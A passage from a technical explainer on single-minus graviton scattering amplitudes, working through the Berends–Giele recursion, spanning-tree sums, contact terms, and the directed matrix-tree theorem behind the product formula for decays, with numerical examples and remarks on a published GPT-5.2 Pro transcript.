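The change from signs to absolute values follows from the extra bracket. For three gravitons, dividing the vertex [12]² by the factor |[12]| from momentum conservation gave |[12]|. The gluon vertex is only [12], so the same division gives the sign of [12]. Multiplying this sign by the extra bracket gives back the graviton result:

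[12] × sg[12] = |[12]|.

This is the identity x sg(x) = |x|. For x = −5, for instance, it reads (−5) × (−1) = 5.

This also changes how the amplitude behaves at a wall. As [12] goes from negative to positive, the gluon amplitude jumps from −1 to +1, whereas the graviton amplitude falls continuously to zero and rises again, with a kink at zero. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) report in *Single-Minus Graviton Amplitudes from Matrix Theory* that, for n gravitons, the stripped amplitude in each chamber is a polynomial of degree n − 2 in the brackets, and its first derivative may be discontinuous at the walls.

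With four particles there is more than one ordering to combine. Serrani and Skvortsov (2026), in *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories*, derived the four-graviton amplitude from gluon amplitudes by putting brackets where the color factors would be. This works because the brackets obey the same algebraic rules as the color factors, antisymmetry and the Jacobi identity. Normalized as in the graviton paper, their result is

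M(1234) = [12][34] A(1234) + [13][24] A(1324).

In the example this is (−21) × (−1) + 24 × 1 = 45, the value found earlier from the delta functions. The signs of the gluon amplitudes make both terms positive.

To get the general formula, insert the expressions for the two A's. The product sg[12] sg[34] turns [12][34] into its absolute value, and sg[13] sg[24] does the same for [13][24]. The two remaining terms have a common factor sg[23] sg[41], which multiplies [12][34] − [13][24]. For any four two-component spinors this difference equals [23][41], so it too becomes an absolute value. The result is

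M(1234) = ½ ( |[12][34]| + |[13][24]| + |[14][23]| ),

or ½ (21 + 24 + 45) = 45. It contains all three ways of dividing four particles into pairs. The gluon amplitude A(1234) contains only two, because 1 and 3 are not neighbors in that order.

Brandhuber and colleagues point out that symmetry and dimensional analysis alone fix the three- and four-graviton results up to an overall factor, but they leave open how far this remains true for more gravitons. They also take the change from signs to absolute values as a hint of a "double copy", a type of relation that builds gravity amplitudes from two copies of gauge-theory ingredients, though they could not identify the two copies. Serrani and Skvortsov construct one such relation by combining a gluon amplitude with a string of brackets that need not define a theory of its own.

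### Why substitution is not enough

Extending the result to gravity was an obvious next step. Guevara and colleagues had already said in the gluon paper that the construction "generalizes directly from gluon to graviton amplitudes", and on the day OpenAI presented that paper, it reported that the graviton version already existed. The recursion does generalize directly, by squaring the bracket and replacing lists with sets, but the product formula for decays does not.

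Replacing each sign in the gluon product with the absolute value of its bracket does not give the graviton amplitude. The order 1234 gives ¼ (7 + 9)(5 + 3) = 32 and the order 1324 gives ¼ (2 + 9)(5 + 12) = 46.75, but the correct value is 45. A graviton amplitude also cannot depend on the order of the particles.

A cut between two neighbors in an ordered list always has the same particles to its left. The difficulty with spanning trees is that the particles on either side of a link depend on the rest of the tree. Gravitons 1 and 3, for example, have z̃ values of 7 and 5. In the tree 1–3–2, cutting the link between them leaves 1 on one side and 3 and 2 on the other, with an average z̃ of 2.5. Graviton 1 has a higher z̃ than graviton 3 and its side has the higher average, so the comparisons agree and the link contributes |[13]| = 2. In the tree 3–1–2, the same cut leaves 1 and 2 together, with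 an average of 3.5, against 5 for graviton 3. Graviton 1's side now has the lower average, so the comparisons disagree and the link contributes zero.

The decay amplitude for gravitons is therefore a sum over trees in which the value of a link can change from one tree to the next. Guevara and colleagues explain in the graviton paper that this rules out a simple determinant like the one Hodges found for MHV graviton amplitudes. To get a product, they had to require that exactly one outgoing graviton have z̃ above the average, a condition the gluon formula does not need. Four outgoing particles with equal ω's and z̃ = 0, 1, 5 and 6 fail this condition because two lie above the average of 3. The graviton product formula therefore does not apply to them, although the gluon formula does and gives A(12345) = −1.

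Serrani and Skvortsov's conversion does not need the extra condition, but it is much longer. It keeps particles 1 and n at the two ends, runs through all orders of the others, and multiplies each gluon amplitude by a string of brackets. For outgoing z̃'s of 0, 1, 2 and 9, all with ω = 1, two of the six orders have zero gluon amplitudes, and the other four contribute 72 + 68 + 256 + 360 = 756. The graviton product formula also applies here, because only one graviton's z̃ is above the average of 3, and it gives 12 × 9 × 7 = 756. For ten gravitons, the conversion runs over 40,320 orders, while the product has eight factors.

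## How is the amplitude calculated for any number of gravitons?

Calculating the four-graviton amplitude took three diagrams and careful treatment of the iε. The ten-graviton amplitude has 2,027,025 diagrams, and the delta functions appear only when the diagrams are combined. Guevara and colleagues replace the diagrams with a recursion, which builds the answer for a set of gravitons from the answers for smaller sets. They solve it first for momenta that are not aligned and then for half-collinear ones. The result is a formula for the stripped amplitude M that contains no delta functions or ε.

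### The recursion for the current

Berends and Giele introduced this kind of recursion for gluons in 1988. It builds the off-shell current F_S of a set S of plus gravitons, whose total momentum is P_S. The bracket [A,B] of two groups equals the sum of [ij] over every i in A and j in B. A single graviton has F = 1, and a larger set has

F_S = 1/(P_S² + iε) × Σ [A,B]² F_A F_B.

The sum runs over all ways of splitting S into two groups, A and B. In every diagram, the last event is a merger of two lines, one carrying the momentum of A and the other the momentum of B. F_A and F_B contain everything that happened before this merger. The vertex contributes [A,B]², and the line that leaves it contributes 1/(P_S² + iε). This is the same procedure as solving the classical field equation wave by wave.

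Suppose, for example, that gravitons 1, 2 and 3 each have ω = 1, with z̃ = 0, 1 and 5. Their square brackets are [12] = −1, [13] = −5 and [23] = −4. For now their directions also differ in z, with z = 1, 0 and 2, so ⟨12⟩ = 1, ⟨13⟩ = −1 and ⟨23⟩ = −2.

For two gravitons the recursion gives F₁₂ = [12]²/(⟨12⟩[12]) = [12]/⟨12⟩ = −1. In the same way, F₁₃ = 5 and F₂₃ = 2. The squared total momentum is the sum of ⟨ij⟩[ij] over all pairs, −1 + 5 + 8 = 12. The group brackets are [12,3] = −9, [13,2] = 3 and [1,23] = −6. The current of all three gravitons is therefore

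F₁₂₃ = (81 × (−1) + 9 × 5 + 36 × 2)/12 = 36/12 = 3.

### A sum over spanning trees

Miller's formula, which appeared earlier without a proof, gives the same number more directly. Each link between two gravitons has the weight [ij]/⟨ij⟩, which here is −1 for the link 1–2, 5 for 1–3 and 2 for 2–3. Multiplying the weights in each of the three spanning trees and adding the products gives (−1)(2) + (5)(2) + (−1)(5) = 3. For a general set S of gravitons, T_S is the sum of these products over all spanning trees. Spanning trees differ from Feynman diagrams in that the gravitons are the points that the links connect, not the outer ends of the branches.

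The proof that T_S solves the recursion starts from an identity for P_S². Take any spanning tree and remove the link e between gravitons u and v. The tree falls into two parts, A_e, which contains u, and B_e, which contains v. Then

P_S² = Σ_e ⟨uv⟩ [A_e,B_e],

with one term for each link. In the tree 1–2–3, the two links give 1 × (−6) + (−2) × (−9) = 12. The tree 1–3–2 gives 6 + 6 and the tree 2–1–3 gives 3 + 9, which are also 12.

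This follows from expanding each [A_e,B_e] into brackets of pairs. Removing link e separates i from j exactly when e lies on the path from i to j, so [ij] appears only in the terms for links on that path. Its total coefficient is therefore the sum of ⟨uv⟩ along the path. Since ⟨uv⟩ = z_u − z_v, the intermediate z's cancel, leaving z_i − z_j = ⟨ij⟩. In the tree 1–2–3, for example, the coefficient of [13] is (z₁ − z₂) + (z₂ − z₃) = z₁ − z₃. The total is the sum of ⟨ij⟩[ij] over all pairs, which is P_S².

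The paper omits the next step, which is in the transcript of the physicists' session with GPT-5.2 Pro that OpenAI (2026) published. The step is to multiply the product of weights for one tree by P_S², written as a sum over that tree's links. In the term for link e, the factor ⟨uv⟩ cancels the denominator of the link's own weight, leaving [A_e,B_e][uv] times the weights of the links inside A_e and inside B_e.

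Every tree that one cut can split into two given groups A and B consists of a tree on A, a tree on B and one link between them, and every choice of link occurs. Adding up [uv] over the possible links gives a second factor of [A,B], so these trees contribute [A,B]² T_A T_B in total, which is the term for A and B in the recursion. In the example, the split into {1, 2} and {3} gets −36 from the tree 1–2–3 and −45 from the tree 2–1–3, which add up to the −81 found before.

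### The master identity

When gravitons line up, the weights become infinite and the iε matters again. The weight of a link is then [uv]²/(⟨uv⟩[uv] + iε). It is convenient to absorb the sign of [uv] into the angle bracket by defining b_e as ⟨uv⟩ times the sign of [uv]. The weight becomes |[uv]|/(b_e + iε), where dividing ε by a positive number makes no difference. The identity for the total momentum becomes

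P_S² = Σ_e c_e b_e,

where c_e is [A_e,B_e] times the sign of [uv]. If [A_e,B_e] and [uv] have the same sign, c_e is positive and we can say that the link "agrees". If the signs are opposite, c_e is negative and the link "disagrees". For outgoing particles this is the same comparison of averages as in the gluon calculation.

The amplitude comes from P_S² times the current. For a tree with m links, this product is

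Π|[uv]| × Σ_k c_k / Π_{j≠k}(b_j + iε),

where the first factor is the product of |[uv]| over all the links. If we ignore ε and put the fractions over a common denominator, their sum is Σc_k b_k divided by the product of all the b's. The numerator is P_S², so the sum is zero when P_S² is zero. This is the old argument that the amplitude vanishes, applied to one spanning tree at a time.

An appendix of the gluon paper gives the correct result when the b's can also be zero. Guevara and colleagues call it the master identity:

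δ(Σc_k b_k) Σ_k c_k / Π_{j≠k}(b_j + iε) = i^(1−m) [Θ(c₁)⋯Θ(c_m) − Θ(−c₁)⋯Θ(−c_m)] δ(b₁)⋯δ(b_m).

The step function Θ(x) is 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x. The square bracket is therefore +1 if all the c's are positive, −1 if they are all negative, and 0 if their signs are mixed. The earlier calculation with x and y was the case m = 2 with coefficients 9 and 3. The chain that dropped out of that calculation had one positive and one negative coefficient.

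The proof treats the b's as energies and uses a Fourier transform to replace them with times t_k, which turns 1/(b_j + iε) into a step function. The delta function on the left introduces another integration variable, γ, so the step function for b_j becomes Θ(γc_j − t_j), apart from constants. In each term of the sum, one of the b's has no fraction, and together with its coefficient c_k this gives the derivative of Θ(γc_k − t_k) with respect to γ. By the product rule, the whole sum is the derivative of the product of all m step functions.

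The integral of a derivative is the difference between the values at the two ends. The product of step functions is 1 as γ goes to plus infinity only if every c is positive, and as γ goes to minus infinity only if every c is negative. The difference does not depend on the times, and the inverse Fourier transform of a constant is a product of delta functions, one for each b.

The delta function on the left of the identity comes from momentum conservation, which imposes four conditions. In the frame where λ_i = (1, z_i), two of them make the λ̃'s add up to zero. The other two fix z_n and require the total momentum P of the plus gravitons to satisfy P² = 0. At this step in OpenAI's transcript, GPT-5.2 Pro discards δ(P²) as redundant. This is not justified as written, but keeping δ(P²) gives the same coefficient.

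### Two vertices

Each spanning tree now has a simple value. It contributes the product of |[uv]| over its links if all of them agree, minus this product if they all disagree, and zero otherwise. Guevara and colleagues collect the two kinds of tree in separate sums:

V = Σ_trees Π_e |[uv]| Θ(−[A_e,B_e]/[uv]),

V̄ = Σ_trees Π_e |[uv]| Θ(+[A_e,B_e]/[uv]).

All the links disagree in V and agree in V̄. V and V̄ are called the retarded and advanced vertices, by analogy with calculations that track the order of events in time, although Klein space has no such order. The difference T̂ = V − V̄ replaces T once the last graviton is on-shell, so the trees contribute −T̂ = V̄ − V to the stripped amplitude.

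This is the complete answer for four gravitons. For five or more, the amplitude has a further contribution, because T_S solves the recursion only when the gravitons are not all aligned.

### Contact terms and preamplitudes

The corrected version of the tree identity is

T_S − δ_S V_S = 1/(P_S² + iε) × Σ [A,B]² T_A T_B.

Here δ_S is a power of i times a product of delta functions that sets all the z's in S equal. Physicists call δ_S V_S a contact term because it is nonzero only where the particles coincide, which here means that their z's are equal. When the momenta are not aligned, this term is zero and the earlier identity holds.

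The contact term also comes from the master identity, with P_S² as an additional variable alongside the b's. In the relation P_S² − Σc_e b_e = 0, P_S² has coefficient 1 and each b_e has coefficient −c_e. The product for all-negative coefficients is always zero because 1 is positive. The product for all-positive coefficients is nonzero only if every c_e is negative, meaning that every link disagrees. The contact term therefore contains V but not V̄.

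Two gravitons have no contact term. Their only link compares [12] with itself, so it agrees and V₁₂ = 0. A set of three can have one, and because the current of three gravitons goes into the current of four, its contact term carries over into every larger set. To keep track of these terms, the authors divide S into blocks, treat each block as a single particle whose λ̃ is the sum over its members, and connect the blocks with T:

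F_S = Σ_partitions T(S₁,…,S_A) × M̄(S₁)δ(S₁) ⋯ M̄(S_A)δ(S_A).

The number M̄(S) is the "preamplitude" of the block S. It measures how strongly the gravitons of S act as one composite particle once their z's are equal. (The block's delta functions, δ_S above, appear here as δ(S).)

In the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues explain why an expression of this form solves the recursion, and the argument carries over to gravity. Substitute the expression for F_A and F_B on the right-hand side. For a fixed division of S into two or more blocks, the different ways of distributing the blocks between A and B add up to T for all the blocks, minus a contact term. The T part is already the right term of the solution. The contact term aligns all of S, so it has to belong to the remaining term, in which S is one block. Matching the two determines the preamplitudes:

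M̄(S) = −Σ V(S₁,…,S_A) M̄(S₁) ⋯ M̄(S_A),

with M̄ = 1 for a single graviton. The sum runs over divisions into at least three blocks, since V is zero for two. A pair of gravitons therefore has M̄ = 0, and three gravitons have M̄ = −V.

### The general formula

The remaining step is to multiply the current of all n − 1 plus gravitons by p_n² and let p_n² go to zero. The master identity turns T into T̂, now with blocks in place of single gravitons, and the result is

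M(1…n) = −Σ T̂(S₁,…,S_A) M̄(S₁) ⋯ M̄(S_A).

The sum runs over all divisions of the plus gravitons 1 to n − 1 into at least two blocks. The right-hand side is a sum of products of absolute values of square brackets, and step functions determine which products contribute. The formula holds for any half-collinear momenta away from the walls, whichever gravitons are incoming.

One can also eliminate the preamplitudes by substituting their definition repeatedly until only single gravitons are left. Guevara and colleagues write the result as a sum over a different set of trees, which resemble Feynman diagrams and have the plus gravitons as leaves. The root contributes −T̂ and has at least two incoming branches, and every other vertex contributes −V and has at least three. For five gravitons there are five such trees. All four plus gravitons meet at the root in one of them, and in each of the others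 three meet at a vertex first and the fourth joins at the root. Every T̂ and V in these trees is itself a sum over spanning trees.

### Three and four gravitons

For three gravitons, the only division is into {1} and {2}, with a single link that agrees. Then V = 0 and V̄ = |[12]|, so M(123) = |[12]|, as before.

For four gravitons, any division into two blocks contains a pair, whose preamplitude is zero, so only the division into single gravitons contributes. This gives M(1234) = V̄ − V for gravitons 1, 2 and 3. In the example from the start of this section, now with all the z's equal, momentum conservation gives graviton 4 ω = −3 and z̃ = 2, so [14] = 6, [24] = 3 and [34] = −9.

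In the tree 1–2–3, both links agree because [1,23] = −6 has the same sign as [12] = −1, and [12,3] = −9 has the same sign as [23] = −4. The tree contributes 1 × 4 = 4. Both links of 1–3–2 also agree, and it contributes 5 × 4 = 20. In 2–1–3, the link between 1 and 2 disagrees because [13,2] = 3 is positive and [12] is negative, so the tree contributes nothing even though its other link agrees. Adding the three contributions gives M(1234) = 24.

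The symmetric formula from the previous section also follows from the three trees. For a tree with two links, the rule for agreement is the same as taking half the sum of two signs, so there are six terms in all. Momentum conservation turns each group bracket into a bracket with graviton 4. For instance, [12,3] = [34]. The two terms that contain the sign of [34] add up to

½ |[12]| ([13] + [23]) sg[34].

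But [13] + [23] is [12,3], which equals [34], so this is ½|[12][34]|. The other four terms combine in pairs in the same way, and the result is

M(1234) = ½ ( |[12][34]| + |[13][24]| + |[14][23]| ) = ½ (9 + 15 + 24) = 24.

This expression is the same however the gravitons are numbered, even if the minus graviton is swapped with a plus one. The stripped amplitude leaves out every factor that depends on helicity. The symmetry is hard to see in the recursion, because the recursion builds trees on three of the gravitons and omits the fourth. The table repeats the calculation with each graviton omitted in turn.

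| Omitted graviton | V̄ (all links agree) | V (all links disagree) | V̄ − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 + 20 = 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 3 | 6 + 18 = 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | 54 | 30 | 24 |
| 1 | 36 | 12 | 24 |

The contributions of individual trees also jump where the amplitude does not. When z̃₂ increases from 1 to 2.4, with z̃₁ still 0 and z̃₃ still 5, the tree 1–3–2 contributes 5 × 2.6 = 13 and the tree 2–1–3 contributes zero. At z̃₂ = 2.6, on the other side of the average, 1–3–2 contributes zero and 2–1–3 contributes 2.6 × 5 = 13. The tree 1–2–3 contributes 6.24 at both values of z̃₂, so the total is 19.24 in both cases.

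### Five gravitons

Contact terms first matter for five gravitons. The possible divisions are four single gravitons, or one single graviton and a block of three, which gives

M(12345) = V̄₁₂₃₄ − V₁₂₃₄ − |[15]|V₂₃₄ − |[25]|V₁₃₄ − |[35]|V₁₂₄ − |[45]|V₁₂₃.

Four gravitons have 16 spanning trees and three gravitons have 3, so the formula written out in full has 2 × 16 + 4 × 3 = 44 terms.

An example with two incoming gravitons shows the contact terms at work. Let gravitons 1 to 4 have ω = 1, −1, 1 and 1, with z̃ = 0, 1, 3 and 7. Graviton 5 then has ω = −2 and z̃ = 4.5. Of the 16 trees on gravitons 1 to 4, five have links that all agree, and they add up to V̄ = 390. In one tree, 3–1–2–4, all the links disagree, which gives V = 18. The other ten are mixed and contribute nothing. Two of the contact terms are nonzero, |[45]|V₁₂₃ = 5 × 2 = 10 and |[35]|V₁₂₄ = 3 × 6 = 18. The amplitude is

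M(12345) = 390 − 18 − 10 − 18 = 344.

Repeating the calculation with graviton 1 omitted instead of graviton 5 gives V̄ = 482 and V = 84, with contact terms of 12 and 42. The result is 482 − 84 − 12 − 42 = 344, the same as before. Without the contact terms, the two calculations would have given 372 and 398, and the amplitude would have depended on which graviton was omitted.

### How fast the formula grows

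There are (n − 1)^(n−3) spanning trees on the n − 1 plus gravitons, as stated in OpenAI's transcript. The table shows this number and the number of terms in the full formula, counted the same way as the 44 terms for five gravitons.

| Gravitons | Spanning trees on the plus gravitons | Terms in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 16 | 44 |
| 6 | 125 | 510 |
| 7 | 1,296 | 7,332 |

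The number of terms grows faster than exponentially, although Guevara and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. Exponential growth would multiply the number of terms by the same factor at every step, and here the factor rises from 6 to more than 14. The formula is no shorter than the list of Feynman diagrams, which has 945 entries for seven gravitons. Its advantage is that each term is an ordinary number calculable from the momenta, since the delta functions have already been dealt with.

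### Why there is no determinant

Amplitudes with two minus gravitons have a much more efficient formula. In an appendix, Guevara and colleagues review the tree formula for these MHV amplitudes, which Nguyen, Spradlin, Volovich and Wen published in 2010. If gravitons n − 1 and n are the minus ones, the formula is a sum over spanning trees on the n − 2 plus gravitons. The link between a and b has the weight

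t_a t_b [ab]/⟨ab⟩, where t_a = ⟨a n⟩⟨a n−1⟩,

and a common factor multiplies the whole sum. The weight depends only on the two gravitons at the ends of the link, plus the two minus gravitons, which are the same for every link.

When each link has a fixed weight, the matrix-tree theorem converts the sum over trees into a determinant. The matrix has one row and one column for each graviton. Each off-diagonal entry is minus the weight of the link between the two gravitons, and each diagonal entry is the sum of the weights of all links to that graviton. Deleting one row and the matching column leaves a smaller matrix whose determinant equals the sum over all spanning trees.

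The three-graviton current from the start of this section had weights −1, 5 and 2. Deleting the row and column of graviton 3 leaves a matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1). Its determinant is 4 − 1 = 3, as expected. Applying the theorem to the MHV tree formula gives the determinant that Hodges found. For ten gravitons, this replaces a sum over 262,144 trees with a seven-by-seven determinant, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly.

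For single-minus amplitudes, the theorem still applies to the current at generic momenta, but not to V and V̄, because there the value of a link can change from one tree to the next. If we ignore this in the four-graviton example and use the fixed weights 1, 5 and 4, the matrix has rows (6, −1) and (−1, 5), and its determinant is 29 instead of 24. The extra 5 is the product of the weights in the tree 2–1–3, which should not contribute. For decays, where V is zero, such a determinant may be too large but never too small, because it includes every tree and all the products are positive.

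This obstacle prevents the use of the matrix-tree theorem, but a short formula of some other form could still exist. At four gravitons, six terms reduce to three for all half-collinear momenta, though this is not obvious from the trees beforehand. Guevara and colleagues leave simplifying the general formula, "if possible", to future work.

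## When does the answer reduce to a simple product?

The general formula has 7,332 terms for seven gravitons, but for some momenta almost all of them are zero and the rest combine into a product of five short sums. This happens when the minus graviton decays into all the others and exactly one of the outgoing gravitons has a z̃ above the average. Guevara and colleagues prove the product formula by applying these two conditions to the general formula.

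### Weights on a line

The first condition is decay kinematics, as for gluons: in some frame, ω_n is negative and the other ω's are positive. Momentum conservation then fixes the incoming graviton once we have chosen the outgoing ones:

ω_n = −(ω₁ + … + ω_{n−1}),

z̃_n = (ω₁z̃₁ + … + ω_{n−1}z̃_{n−1}) / (ω₁ + … + ω_{n−1}).

We can picture each outgoing graviton as a weight ω_i at position z̃_i on a seesaw, which balances at the weighted average, z̃_n. Each outgoing graviton has an excess ω_i(z̃_i − z̃_n), which is positive to the right of the balance point and negative to the left, and the excesses add up to zero.

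The decay region adds the second condition, that exactly one outgoing graviton lies to the right of the balance point. Guevara and colleagues call it the outlier. They give it the number n − 1 and number the rest from left to right:

z̃₁ < z̃₂ < … < z̃_{n−2} < z̃_n < z̃_{n−1}.

The outlier must have enough weight, or be far enough from the average, to balance all the others. In the four-graviton example from the previous section, the outgoing gravitons have ω = 1 and z̃ = 0, 1 and 5. The average z̃ is 2 and the excesses are −2, −1 and 3, so these momenta are in the decay region, with graviton 3 as the outlier.

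Both conditions seem to depend on the frame, because the sign of ω does in Klein space. In the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues restate the first one without a frame. If we draw each λ̃ as an arrow from the origin of a plane, with horizontal component ω and vertical component ωz̃, decay kinematics means that some line through the origin separates arrow n from all the others. The second condition means that exactly one outgoing arrow lies above the line along arrow n, which has slope z̃_n. Equivalently, [an] is positive for every outgoing graviton a except the outlier, and Lorentz transformations do not change these brackets.

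### Every tree has a link that agrees

The general formula contains V, the sum over spanning trees whose links all disagree, and V̄, the sum over those whose links all agree. When all the gravitons in a tree are outgoing, a link agrees if its endpoint with the higher z̃ is on the side with the higher average. For gluons in a fixed order, we saw that the comparisons cannot disagree at every cut. The same is true of every spanning tree, because of an identity that holds for any tree on a set of gravitons:

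Σ_e (z̃_u − z̃_v) [A_e,B_e] = Σ_{i<j} ω_i ω_j (z̃_i − z̃_j)².

The left-hand side has one term for each link e, which joins u to v and separates the set into A_e and B_e. The right-hand side has one term for each pair of gravitons. The paper calls this a weighted-variance identity because the right-hand side, divided by the square of the total ω, is the weighted variance of the z̃'s. The paper doesn't write the identity out, but the statement and proof are in OpenAI's transcript.

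The identity is the earlier formula for P_S² as a sum over links, with every z_i replaced by z̃_i, and the same path argument proves it. Physically, when z = z̃ and ω is positive, the momenta are real momenta of ordinary spacetime with positive energy and p_y = 0. The right-hand side is then the squared mass of a group of massless particles, which is positive unless they all travel in the same direction.

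In the four-graviton example, the pairs contribute 1 + 25 + 16 = 42. In the tree 2–1–3, the link between 1 and 2 contributes (−1) × 3 = −3 and the link between 1 and 3 contributes (−5) × (−9) = 45, which also gives 42. The negative term comes from a link that disagrees and the positive term from one that agrees. Since the total is positive, every tree has at least one link that agrees. That link's step function in V is zero, so no tree contributes to V, and V = 0 for any set of two or more outgoing gravitons.

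This requires the ω's to be positive. In the five-graviton example with V = 18, a second graviton was incoming, and its negative ω made some terms on the right-hand side negative.

### One term of the recursion remains

In the general formula, a block of outgoing gravitons acts like a single outgoing graviton whose ω is the block's total and whose z̃ is the block's weighted average. The argument above therefore also applies to blocks, and V is zero for any collection of blocks and single gravitons. Every term in the preamplitude M̄ of a block of three or more gravitons contains a factor V, so these preamplitudes are zero, as those of pairs always are.

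Only the division into single gravitons is left. It contributes V̄ − V, and V = 0, so

M(1…n) = V̄(1,…,n−1).

For seven gravitons this has 1,296 terms, one for each spanning tree, instead of 7,332.

The first condition alone is enough to show that the amplitude is not zero. Suppose we link the outgoing gravitons in a chain, in order of z̃. Wherever we cut the chain, every graviton on one side has a lower z̃ than every graviton on the other, so all the links agree. The chain contributes the product of the brackets between neighbors, which is positive if the z̃'s are all different, and no other tree contributes a negative amount. The single-minus amplitude is therefore positive in all decay kinematics with distinct z̃'s, for any number of gravitons. The corresponding color-ordered gluon amplitude is often zero.

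### Increasing trees

V̄ is still hard to simplify, because whether a link agrees can depend on the rest of the tree. The second condition removes this dependence.

Suppose cutting a link leaves groups A and B. Since λ̃_B = −λ̃_n − λ̃_A, we have [A,B] = [n,A], which has the same sign as the total excess of A. The group with the positive total excess therefore has the higher average. In the decay region, every graviton except the outlier has a negative excess, so the group without the outlier has a negative total. The two totals add up to zero, so the outlier's group has a positive total and therefore the higher average, whichever other gravitons are in it.

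A link then agrees exactly when its endpoint on the outlier's side has the higher z̃. For all the links to agree, z̃ must rise at every step on the path from any graviton to the outlier. Such trees are called increasing trees. In the four-graviton example, 1–2–3 and 1–3–2 are increasing, but 2–1–3 is not, because the path from 2 to the outlier first steps down to 1.

An increasing tree links each graviton other than the outlier to one with a higher z̃. The lowest graviton has n − 2 choices, the next has n − 3, and so on down to one, which gives (n − 2)! trees. For five gravitons, 6 of the 16 spanning trees are increasing, and for ten, 40,320 of the 4,782,969 are.

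### The directed matrix-tree theorem

The matrix-tree theorem requires fixed weights, and for increasing trees we can fix them if we give each link a direction. If j has the higher z̃, we draw an arrow from i to j with weight |[ij]| and none from j to i. An increasing tree is then a set of arrows that leads from every graviton to the outlier.

A directed version of the theorem adds up such trees. *An elementary proof of a matrix tree theorem for directed graphs* (2019) calls it Tutte's theorem. The smallest useful example has three vertices, with vertex 3 as the root, the place where all the arrows must lead. Suppose there are four arrows:

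- from 1 to 2, with weight a
- from 1 to 3, with weight b
- from 2 to 1, with weight c
- from 2 to 3, with weight d

In a tree that leads to vertex 3, vertices 1 and 2 each have exactly one outgoing arrow. There are four ways to choose these arrows, with products ac, ad, bc and bd. The choice ac is not a tree, because its arrows run from 1 to 2 and back to 1 without reaching 3. The other three are trees, so the sum over trees is ad + bc + bd.

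Now write a matrix with one row for each vertex except the root. The diagonal entry is the total weight of the arrows that leave the vertex, and each other entry is minus the weight of the arrow from the row's vertex to the column's vertex. The rows are (a + b, −a) and (−c, c + d), and the determinant is

(a + b)(c + d) − ac = ad + bc + bd.

The product of the diagonal entries contains all four choices, and the off-diagonal entries subtract the one with a loop.

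Larger graphs work the same way. The product of the diagonal entries includes every way of choosing one outgoing arrow for each vertex except the root. As *An introduction to graph theory* (2023) notes at the start of its proof, the chosen arrows either form a tree or contain a loop. In the determinant's other terms, loops replace some diagonal entries, and each loop brings a factor of −1. A choice of arrows with one loop therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. A choice with two loops appears with coefficients 1, −1, −1 and 1, which also cancel, so only the trees are left.

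### The product formula

In the four-graviton example, the arrow from 1 to 2 has weight 1, the arrow from 1 to 3 has weight 5, and the arrow from 2 to 3 has weight 4. There is no arrow from 2 to 1. The matrix has rows (6, −1) and (0, 4), so its determinant is 6 × 4 = 24, the same amplitude as before. The undirected matrix gave too large a value because it included the tree 2–1–3, which needs the missing arrow from 2 to 1.

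The zero is not special to this example. All arrows point from lower to higher z̃, so if the rows and columns are in order of z̃, every entry below the diagonal is zero. The determinant of such a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, and the entry for graviton i is the total weight of the arrows that leave it. Since [ji] is positive when j has the higher z̃, this gives

M(1…n) = Π_i Σ_{j>i} [ji],

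where i runs from 1 to n − 2 and j runs from i + 1 to n − 1.

The determinant is convenient for this last step but not necessary. If every arrow points upward, no choice of arrows can contain a loop, so every choice is a tree. Multiplying out the product gives each tree exactly once.

The five-graviton decay from the comparison with gluons had outgoing z̃'s of 0, 1, 2 and 9, all with ω = 1, so graviton 4 is the outlier. The matrix has rows (12, −1, −2), (0, 9, −1) and (0, 0, 7), so

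M(12345) = 12 × 9 × 7 = 756.

The table lists the six increasing trees. Graviton 3 always links to the outlier, with weight 7.

| Graviton 1 links to | Graviton 2 links to | Product of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 × 1 × 7 = 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 × 8 × 7 = 56 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 × 1 × 7 = 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 × 8 × 7 = 112 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 × 1 × 7 = 63 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 |

The products add up to 756. If we had included all 16 spanning trees, the sum would have been 1,134.

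For ten gravitons, the factors contain 36 brackets in total, few enough to evaluate by hand.

The paper's introduction gives a form of the formula that does not require sorting the gravitons. The factor for each outgoing graviton a except the outlier is the sum of the positive brackets [aj], where j can also be the incoming graviton. For graviton 3 in the last example, [31] = 2, [32] = 1, [34] = −7 and [35] = 4. The positive ones add up to 7, the same factor as before. This works because momentum conservation makes each graviton's brackets [aj] add up to zero, so the positive ones balance the negative ones. The factor is therefore also half the sum of the absolute values, here ½ (2 + 1 + 7 + 4) = 7, which is the factor for adding a low-energy graviton.

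### Where the amplitude is smooth

For general half-collinear momenta, the expression for the amplitude can change when a bracket between two gravitons or two groups of gravitons changes sign. The product contains only brackets between individual gravitons, so inside the decay region the amplitude stays smooth when a group bracket vanishes. In the five-graviton example, [2,13] = 0 because gravitons 1 and 3 have an average z̃ of 1, the same as graviton 2. Some of the step functions in V₁₂₃ jump at this point, but V₁₂₃ is zero on both sides.

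When two gravitons below the average change places, however, the amplitude does have a kink. Let three outgoing gravitons have ω = 1 and z̃ = −t, t and 3, with t between −1 and 1. The average is 1, so the third is always the outlier, and

M(1234) = 9 + 6|t| − 3t².

The slope jumps from −6 to 6 as t passes through zero. At this kind of kink, the delta function appears in the second derivative, although the paper describes it as appearing in the first.

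Guevara and colleagues therefore divide the decay region into (n − 2)! chambers, one for each ordering of the gravitons below the average. In each chamber the amplitude is a single polynomial. Renumbering the gravitons turns the polynomial for one chamber into the polynomial for another.

### The mirror case

OpenAI's transcript also gives a product when exactly one outgoing graviton lies below the average. Reversing the line changes the sign of every bracket but leaves V̄ unchanged, because V̄ depends only on absolute values and ratios of brackets. Each graviton above the average now links to one with a lower z̃, and the lowest graviton takes the place of the outlier.

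The first four-graviton example, for which the delta functions gave an amplitude of 45, is of this kind. Its outgoing gravitons had z̃ = 0, 5 and 7, which average 4. The graviton at 5 contributes a factor of 5, and the one at 7 contributes 7 + 2 = 9, so the product is again 45.

If three outgoing gravitons have different z̃'s, either one or two of them are above the average, unless the middle one is exactly at the average. The two products therefore cover all four-graviton decays. They also agree when the middle graviton is at the average. With z̃ = 0, 2.5 and 5, for example, the first gives 7.5 × 2.5 and the second gives 2.5 × 7.5.

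### Two gravitons above the average

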